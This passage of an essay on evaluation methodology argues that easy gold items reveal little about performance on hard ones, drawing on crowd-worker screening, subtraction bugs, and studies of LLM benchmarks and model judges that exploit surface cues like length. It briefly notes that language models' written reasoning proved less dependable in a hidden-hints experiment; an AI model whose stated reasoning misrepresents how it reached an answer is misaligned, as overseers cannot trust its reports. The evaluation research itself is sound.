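If the best group made no mistakes on the easiest questions, a worker from the worst group would get 96% of them right. That worker would have a 44% chance of scoring 20 out of 20 on a test of such questions. An employer who used this test would hire many people who do badly on hard questions.

Some of this pattern follows from how Abraham and colleagues formed the groups. The easiest questions are by definition those that almost everyone got right, so the workers couldn't differ much on them. "Right" also meant agreeing with the majority, which may be wrong on a hard question, so a few experts could count as poor workers. Still, the gaps grow steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest, and the best and worst workers are already 36 points apart on questions of medium difficulty.

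These results are consistent with the cattle experiment, in which an easy test did help. Unscreened workers in that experiment mislabelled 9% of the easy pictures even after voting, so an easy test could still screen out careless people. After those people are removed, adding more easy items is a slow way to find out who is good at the hard ones.

### A subtraction rule that fails only with borrowing

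Neither study looked at the rules people use, and a person can get easy items right with a wrong rule. A well-known case is the "smaller-from-larger" error in school subtraction, one of the systematic errors that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied in the 1970s. In each column, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. For 87 − 34, this gives the correct answer, 53. For 84 − 37, the pupil takes 4 from 7 and 3 from 8 and again gets 53, although the right answer is 47.

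The rule fails only on items that need borrowing, and it fails on all of them. A column that needs borrowing happens to come out right when its two digits differ by exactly 5, but the next column is then wrong because the pupil hasn't borrowed from it. For 82 − 37, the pupil writes 55 instead of 45.

A second pupil might borrow correctly but forget to reduce the digit they borrowed from. The table compares the two errors.

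| Item | Right answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows but doesn't reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 − 34 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 82 − 37 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 84 − 37 | 47 | 53 | 57 |

Both pupils get full marks on a test of items like 87 − 34, however long it is. Both get 82 − 37 wrong, but their answers don't show which error each pupil makes. With 84 − 37, a teacher can also tell the errors apart, because each leads to a different wrong answer. A teacher who knows which errors to expect can therefore learn more here from one well-chosen item than from a hundred easy ones.

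### Benny's rules for decimals

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old who seemed to be doing very well at mathematics. Pupils in Benny's course worked alone through a fixed sequence of units and needed at least 80% to pass each test. He had completed more units than most of the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils.

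Erlwanger interviewed him and found that he had his own rules for decimals. He treated the digits as whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. This works for multiplication, so he correctly got 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, but he also did it for addition and got 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and then placed a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. He knew that different fractions could give the same decimal and saw nothing wrong with it.

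A pupil who adds decimals this way would fail almost any test of the skill, so Benny's rules can't fully explain his passes. Erlwanger describes another habit that may have helped. An aide marked the answers against a key, and when Benny scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The key listed only one form of each answer, so an equivalent fraction counted as wrong. Benny compared finding the expected answers to "a wild goose chase". Like an automatic checker that looks only at a language model's final answer, the aide's marking couldn't show whether the method was right.

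Benny's case alone can't show how common this is among people who pass tests. But his teacher trusted his passes because she assumed, as people usually do, that he couldn't have got so far without understanding the earlier work.

### Known errors in people

People's errors are easier to test for than networks' errors, even though they come in many kinds. VanLehn writes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that Brown and Burton's studies of skills such as subtraction found a "surprisingly large variety of bugs", meaning small misconceptions that cause systematic errors. Pupils can also have several bugs at once, and 100 basic bugs would make 4,950 possible pairs.

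Subtraction has the advantage that researchers have catalogued its bugs. Brown and VanLehn report that their group used two computer programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyse the work of thousands of pupils, and compiled an extensive list of precisely defined subtraction bugs. A test writer can use such a list to check that every bug leads to a wrong answer on at least one item. The keystone argument depends on this kind of knowledge being available, but it probably isn't for most of the tasks that employers give to crowd workers.

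The list isn't a complete solution even for subtraction, because a pupil may show a bug on some items and not on others. But a teacher can also ask a pupil how they got an answer, as Erlwanger did, and Benny described his rules well enough to predict his mistakes. Language models' written reasoning was less dependable in the experiment with hidden hints. A list of one model's errors may also be out of date after retraining, because the new model may have learned a different rule.

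### Exam questions written for people

To find out whether items that are easy for people are also easy for models, researchers need to give both the same items, or at least know how hard people find them. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The models were released before the 2024 exam, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. More than 50 teachers marked the written answers without knowing that models had produced them.

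The researchers compared the models' scores with the curve that the Rasch model predicts, on which scores fall as questions get harder. They measured the fit with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the curve) / (sum of squared errors of the average).

A perfect fit gives 1, and predicting the average score for every question gives 0. The result was −0.23, so the curve's squared errors were 23% larger than those from predicting the average. Some models did about as well on the last, hardest questions of a paper as on the first.

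The low R² is weaker evidence than it seems. The steepness of a Rasch curve is fixed, so the curve can fit badly just because the difficulty ratings use a different scale. Lei and colleagues also report low correlations between difficulty and score, which are more convincing because they don't depend on the scale.

But the study didn't compare the models with actual pupils. The difficulty ratings combine experts' labels with language models' judgements, and the "human" curve is theoretical. Real pupils' scores might not fit that curve either with the same ratings. The results show that the models' scores were only weakly related to the questions' rated difficulty, which isn't quite the same as how hard pupils would find them.

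### Pairs of easy and hard problems

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built each hard problem from an easy one instead of using difficulty ratings. An easy problem might ask how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Solving the hard problem requires everything needed to solve the easy one. Their benchmark, ConsisEval, has 732 such pairs in mathematics, programming and following instructions.

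Their consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy problem if it has solved the hard one. With P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) for the chances of solving the easy and hard problem in pair i,

P(easy | hard) = Σ P(aᵢ)·P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ).

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, but put the human score at 100% "theoretically", leaving aside the careless mistakes that people do make. Every error counted against the models, including some that sound like human slips, such as misreading the question.

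An examiner with easy gold items needs the reverse, the chance that a model solves the hard problem if it has solved the easy one. This follows from the published figures:

P(hard | easy) = P(easy | hard) × hard accuracy / easy accuracy.

The table gives the results for three of the models. The last number in each cell comes from this formula.

| Model | Mathematics: easy / hard / hard if easy solved | Programming: easy / hard / hard if easy solved |
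|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.2% / 92.8% / 93.4% | 85.5% / 80.8% / 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.9% / 65.6% / 68.5% | 71.4% / 62.3% / 70.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.5% / 23.2% / 27.5% | 34.5% / 20.7% / 44.8% |

In mathematics, a model that solves the easy problem is only slightly more likely to solve the hard one built on it. For Llama 2 70B, solving the easy problem raises the chance of solving the hard one from 23.2% to 27.5%. In programming, that chance more than doubles, probably because the model fails most of the easy problems, so solving one suggests that it can do that kind of task. The increase is small again for GPT-4 Turbo, which solves most of both the easy and the hard problems.

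Stronger models have long since replaced these, but the calculation shows that a model can have a high consistency score and still fail most of the hard problems. Llama 2 70B had a consistency score of 83.7% in mathematics, yet it failed more than 70% of the hard problems whose easy versions it could solve. An examiner should therefore ask for both figures.

### Whether any level of difficulty is safe

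*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024, *Nature*) reports that items that are easy for people also tend to be easy for models. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of low difficulty in which either they made no mistakes or people could be relied on to notice the mistakes. People therefore could not fully trust these models even on easy items.

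In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, which differed in size or in how much they could reason. For each puzzle, the researchers knew how many of 10,000 players had found each word.

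Words that people often missed were also harder for the models, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. But 83% to 91% of players found words such as "data", "loll" and "acai", which 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed. Most of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, which did poorly overall, but most of the nine Claude and GPT configurations must have missed these words too, since at most two or three configurations found each one.

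Tuck and Verma suggest that the models avoid words with unusual spelling patterns even when those words fit the rules. The players had an advantage because they could use hints, such as a list of how many words begin with each pair of letters. The hints may have raised their success rates but seem unlikely to explain such large gaps on familiar words.

Neither people nor models have a level of difficulty at which they make no errors, so it is more useful to check whether a model's errors are rare enough on items that people find easy. The Spelling Bee results show that an average can hide particular items on which nearly every model fails.

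### Dutch puzzles that people and models both find hard

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, found more agreement between people and models. Each of their 200 test puzzles gives three clues to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to "advocaat". Three people attempted each puzzle and were right 54% of the time on average. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them.

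| Model | None (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |

Model accuracy generally rises with the number of people who solved the puzzle, although the pattern is less clear for weak models. Three answers per puzzle are a crude measure of difficulty, but chance alone doesn't explain the groups. If every puzzle had been equally hard, with a 54% chance of success, all three people would have failed on about 19 puzzles and succeeded on about 31. In fact, all three failed on 43 and succeeded on 57.

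GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three quarters of the puzzles that none of the three people could solve. Anyone who expected it to fail where people fail would have badly underestimated it. It also failed about one in twenty of the puzzles that all three people solved.

This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlations that Kordi and colleagues found between human and model difficulty. One likely reason is that the studies measured human difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues used proxies such as school grade and answer length, while the two word-puzzle studies recorded how often people succeeded. The type of task may also matter, since word puzzles depend heavily on vocabulary, and both people and models know common words better.

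The Dutch results support this second explanation. Puzzles with more common answers were easier for both people (correlation 0.34) and models (0.45), so the two can find the same puzzles hard without solving them in the same way. van Noord and Voors also tried a search program that matched the words of the clues with descriptions from Dutch Wikipedia, the source of the clues. It picked the right answer out of 2,087 candidates for 69% of the puzzles, more than the people solved. The comparison isn't fair to the people, who had no list of candidates, but the result shows that matching text can be enough to solve many of these puzzles.

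### What a single factor can't show

Models also resemble each other in which benchmarks they do well on. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. In its simplest form,

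score = benchmark average + loading × general factor + remainder,

where the loading says how strongly a benchmark depends on the factor. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76.

This helps an examiner who wants to predict a model's results on one benchmark from its results on another. It supports the assumption that one number can summarise a model's ability, at least when comparing models that differ greatly in strength. Among models of similar strength, the remaining 25% matters more.

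However, the factor doesn't show that models solve items as people do, because it only reflects how scores correlate. If the longest option were usually correct on all ten benchmarks, and models differed mainly in how closely they followed this cue, those that followed it most closely would score highest on every benchmark. The analysis would then find one strong factor. Vocabulary, height and running speed would likewise share a strong factor among children aged four to fourteen because all three increase with age, even though they don't depend on the same ability.

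The analysis also used total scores rather than individual items, so two models that each get 80 out of 100 items right count as equal even if one fails on the hardest 20 and the other on 20 that any child could do.

A small comparison with people in the same study shows how much the factor leaves out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 10 models and 11 people versions of two psychological tests and compared which versions were harder for each model and for the people. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's results matched each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative. With so few people and test versions, the individual figures are uncertain.

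One test suggests a reason for the disagreement. The solver opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People's main problem was remembering what they had already opened. Their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, out of 1, when they could see the history of their moves. The models always had this history, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on pictures rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what the pictures already showed. So even if a model does very well on the test in words, it can find the picture version hard, while people find it easy once they can see their past moves.

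## Checks on models that replace human raters

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. Developers usually approve one by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, and the result depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard items in the gold set.

### How an average hides the hard items

Suppose a judge is right on 98% of easy items and 55% of hard ones. If 90% of the gold items are easy, it scores

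0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 55% = 93.7%.

If 60% of the cases it meets in use are hard, its accuracy there is

0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 55% = 72.2%.

A rival judge that is right on 92% of both kinds of item would score 92% on the gold set and in use. A developer who chose by gold score would reject it and lose almost 20 points of accuracy in use.

Scoring the hard items separately would expose the problem if there were enough of them. A gold set of 500 items with this mix contains 50 hard ones. The standard error of the judge's accuracy on those is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50), or 7 points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points. For yes/no verdicts, the developer couldn't distinguish this judge from one that guesses at random on hard items. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 380 hard items.

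*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet "eminently suitable" as its judge after comparing it with human experts. Eleven experts graded 925 answers. Claude agreed with their consensus on 89.4%, and the experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. But the two rates can be close even if the disagreements fall on different answers. The experts may have split over borderline cases while Claude got clear ones wrong.

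Scores on different judging tests can differ as much as in the example. *Verdict* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 96% on XSTest, a safety test, while many leading models of the time did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers in areas such as reasoning, maths and programming, labelled for objective correctness. According to *JudgeBench*, crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to correctness on such tasks, so a judge that matches those preferences may still be unable to tell which answer is right. The two tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) found that LLM judges' agreement with people varied widely across 20 datasets, and recommends checking a judge against human labels for the task it will be used on.

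### Questions the judge can't answer itself

A case can be hard for a model judge because the judge cannot answer the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 questions written by business and finance professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chat models. Six models answered all 200 questions, and the researchers collected three human grades for each of the 1,200 answers. They excluded the 14% of answers without a clear human verdict. For the rest, they measured agreement between the human verdicts and those of five model judges using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

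In one task, the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, using its own answer to the question as a reference. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Some of this drop is unsurprising, since the judge's reference was wrong on those questions. But even without a reference, judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer.

The judges recovered much of the lost agreement when they received expert-written references, so these questions were possible to grade. With such references, even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better than GPT-4o did without them. The results are consistent with a judge that picks whichever answer resembles its own. This shortcut works on every question the judge can answer correctly, so a gold set made up of such questions can't reveal it.

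Expert references are slow to produce. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. Using a model's answers unchecked is risky, since 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Checking a model's answers may be a reasonable compromise. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no reference.

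However, a correct reference answer doesn't always help. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training, and that common changes to the prompt help only a little. These conflicts are most likely on questions the judge would get wrong without the reference, where having one matters most.

### Cases that people find easy to score

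Developers who send human raters only the cases that people find difficult may miss errors that a model judge makes on the rest. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which models scored children's short written answers. He measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones. How well human scorers agreed on a question had no detectable effect on how well models agreed with people. Some of the questions that people found easiest to score were the hardest for models.

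All 890 results come from the same ten questions, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship. But even a few questions that models score badly despite being easy for people to score are enough to show that ease for human raters doesn't guarantee accurate scoring by a model.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had many more cases. Eight people and 17 small open models rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted an extended Rasch model to each group's ratings:

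log odds of the next higher score = summary quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for that score.

They then measured how hard each case was to judge by how far the ratings were from the model's predictions:

hardness = average of |rating − predicted rating|.

Human raters' and models' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values for individual cases had a correlation of only 0.09. For the three human experts and the larger models alone, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. So models can rank summaries much as experts do even though different cases are hard for them.

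The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because hardness values based on a few ratings are noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The differences between criteria are more reliable, since each criterion is based on 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its hardness was above its group's median. By that measure, 75% of the factual consistency cases were hard for models and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% of the coherence cases. Unpredictable ratings aren't necessarily wrong, but a developer who checks a judge mainly on coherence may learn little about how well it checks facts.

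### Judges that approve almost everything

A judge can also do well on a gold set by rarely objecting to anything. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether models can check the labels of grammar items. Each item is a pair of sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", with a label marking the acceptable one. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. The researchers counted a label as unsupported if at most half of the people chose the sentence it marked as acceptable, which was true of 19 pairs.

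Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna were asked to choose the better sentence in each pair. The table compares the models with people, and its last row gives the calculated result for a checker that accepts every label.

| Checker | Agreement with the majority of other people | Unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| The three models | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
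| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Accepts every label | about 94.5% | 0% |

Judged only by agreement, the models look slightly better than five people, but so does a checker that does nothing. The figures for unsupported labels are uncertain because there were only 19 such labels. The difference was much smaller in a set of 1,693 French pairs with 112 unsupported labels, of which the models caught 38% to 46% and one person caught 50%. Some unsupported labels may also reflect dialect rather than a mistake by the benchmark's creators.

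*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a similar pattern in judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs by school pupils. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% is 92% accurate if 95% of the gold items are valid, but only 60.5% accurate if half are. Reporting the two rates separately requires no additional labels.

A developer who knows both rates can correct the judge's overall results. If the judge accepts a share A of all outputs, then

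share valid = (A − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

This judge accepts 75% of invalid outputs. If it accepts 85.5% of all outputs, an estimated (85.5 − 75) / (96 − 75) = 50% of them are valid. The correction in *Beyond Consensus* is more elaborate but also needs only a small set of human labels. The paper reports a maximum estimation error of 1.2%.

But such a correction can be far off if the judge is less accurate on the new cases than on the gold items. If its false acceptance rate on the new cases is 80% instead of 75%, the true share of valid outputs is 34%, not the 50% that the correction gives. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven judge accuracy can bias results and offers a version of its method that treats parts of the test set separately. This version still requires some labels from each part, and it corrects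 the total rather than individual verdicts.

Using a model to clean a gold set may remove sound items that other models would fail. Tang and Qu also had the models rate each sentence on its own. Gemini didn't rate the right sentence higher in some pairs whose labels people supported. Ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on the supported pairs that Gemini accepted. Deleting every pair Gemini flagged raised the ten models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting pairs at random, and by 13.4 points more in a repetition with Dutch sentences.

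### Length, and what a label set can detect

Length is one surface cue that judges seem to follow. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven models graded sentences on whether they claimed more than the evidence supported. All seven gave slightly better grades to longer sentences, with correlations of 0.025 to 0.114, the largest of which explains only about 1% of the variation in grades. Some of this preference may be justified, because deleting a word like "may" from a claim can make it both shorter and worse. Chen and colleagues also cite a large audit of 21 judges that found almost no preference for length.

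Even if the judge has little length bias, length can make its test uninformative. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on public sets of answer pairs, using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors picked the preferred answer 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, 62.4% on RewardBench and 67.4% on MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. Guessing would get 50%. On another set, whose labels came from how the answers had been generated, the predictors reached 99.6%, so a judge could match nearly all of those labels without reading for meaning.

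Chen and colleagues propose reporting a label set's validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface-only predictor,

with both terms corrected for chance. If validation power is close to zero, agreement with the labels is no evidence of skill, however high it is. If people reach a kappa of 0.8 and the predictor 0.3, a judge has 0.5 in which to show that it does more than follow surface cues.

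Cues are hard to remove from a benchmark. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but in the released set, a judge that always chooses the shorter one is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench instead combines each pair of answers with three levels of style, so that style varies independently of correctness, and its labels were the hardest to predict.

The surface-only predictor uses existing labels, but estimating human agreement requires several people to label the same items. Like a part-input test, the measurement shows only that a cue is available, not that the judge uses it. It also can't detect cues that the simple predictors don't cover, such as resemblance to the judge's own answer. Validation power is undefined for items that nobody can label, because there is no human agreement to measure.

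### Building a check that a shortcut would fail

The most direct check is to report the judge's accuracy by difficulty, based on what is hard for the judge rather than for people. Krumdick and colleagues' split is a good choice because it only requires the judge to answer each question first. Labelling takes the most work. At an hour per question, an expert would need more than nine working weeks to label the 380 hard items required for a 5-point margin of error. The hardest group will also leave out items that no one could label, and the judge may do worse on those.

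A test that uses cue-conflicting pairs, in which the cue favors the wrong answer, needs fewer items because it targets a particular shortcut. To test for a length shortcut, the examiner includes as many pairs where the longer answer is right as pairs where the shorter one is. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets 50% overall, but scores 100% on the first kind of pair and 0% on the second.

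Another way to make pairs is to edit an item. Chen and colleagues measured two rates:

invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same,

sensitivity = share of meaningful edits after which it changes.

A judge's invariance is how often its verdict stays the same after a harmless edit, such as reordering a sentence, and its sensitivity is how often its verdict changes after a meaningful edit, such as turning a result about one region into a claim about every region. A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so neither rate is informative alone. Seven judges, mostly small or inexpensive models, averaged 94.5% invariance and 31.9% sensitivity. They detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge.

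Making good edits takes work. Three people labelled all 478 edits in that study, and 246 of the 288 meaningful ones and 96 of the 190 harmless ones were usable. Tests also need repeating, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. In an example from Hardy, ChatGPT gave an essay 1 point out of 2 when the prompt described the pupil as "White" and 0 when the word was "Black", but a single pair of scores can't show that this word caused the difference.

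Examiners can test a judge model by editing items, even when nobody can label the originals. For instance, swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change which one the judge prefers, but a judge that is consistently wrong also passes this test. Examiners can also insert a known error into an answer and see whether the grade falls, although deliberate errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

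An examiner can create new items with reliable labels with little effort by building each answer from parts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote ten-point checklists for 15 science questions and built 210 answers, each containing some of the points. The answers usually replaced a missing point with a sentence that made a different claim about the same topic. A judge that only checks whether the topic comes up would accept these sentences.

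Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Zhu had made this set harder than an earlier version, on which judges from the same model family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct scores. An examiner who tested the judges only on the earlier version would have found almost nothing wrong. Like newly written counterparts of old tests, new items also rule out memorised answers. But they can't include errors that the writer didn't think of or couldn't recognise, which are likely to be common among the hardest cases.

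### When nobody can label the hardest cases

Without labels, developers may measure how consistent a judge's scores are. Zhu computed a standard consistency statistic, which compares scores on different points of the checklist, and got 0.522 for the judge's scores and 0.523 for the correct ones. An error-free judge would therefore have had almost the same result, so the statistic reflects the answers more than the judge.

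A panel of several judges gives more information. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how risky a panel's majority verdict is from three signals: how undecided the panel is, how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' answers predict, and how much the verdict depends on things like the order of the answers. They convert each signal to a percentile z between 0 and 1 and combine them:

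risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)·(1 − z₂)·(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

On questions from MMLU, the panel was wrong on 23% of all items but on only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, it was wrong on 37% of all items and 24% of the lowest-risk half. The risk score can help decide which verdicts to send to people, but the others can still be wrong. The score is weakest when all the judges confidently make the same mistake, as they would if they shared a shortcut, because the panel then seems certain.

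When even people can't decide on the right label for some cases, a developer can at least report a range for the judge's accuracy. If nobody can label 20% of cases and the judge is right on 90% of the others, its overall accuracy is between 72% and 92%, depending on how it does on the unlabelled cases. Reporting 90% would assume that it does equally well on them.

### What easy checks are good for

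Easy items can still rule out poor judges. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), judges were given reference answers and had to mark responses to 400 trivia questions. This was easy for people, who agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Of the 13 judges, including two simple text-matching programs, only three agreed very closely with people. Many of the language models sometimes rejected answers that were identical to the reference.

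A judge that makes mistakes on easy items is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones, and testing for such mistakes is inexpensive. With 100 easy items and a pass mark of 95, a judge that is right on 98% of such items passes about 98% of the time, while one that is right on 85% passes about 0.2% of the time. The developer can then use the expensive hard items only on the judges that pass.

The right pass mark depends on what the judge is used for. In Thakur and colleagues' study, judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than 10 points away from the score people gave it. A program that only checked whether an answer contained the reference answer ranked the nine tested models almost exactly as people did (correlation 0.99), although its verdicts on individual answers were much less accurate than those of the best judges. Failing an easy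 check is therefore a good reason to reject a judge whose individual verdicts matter, but not always a good reason to reject one used only to rank models.
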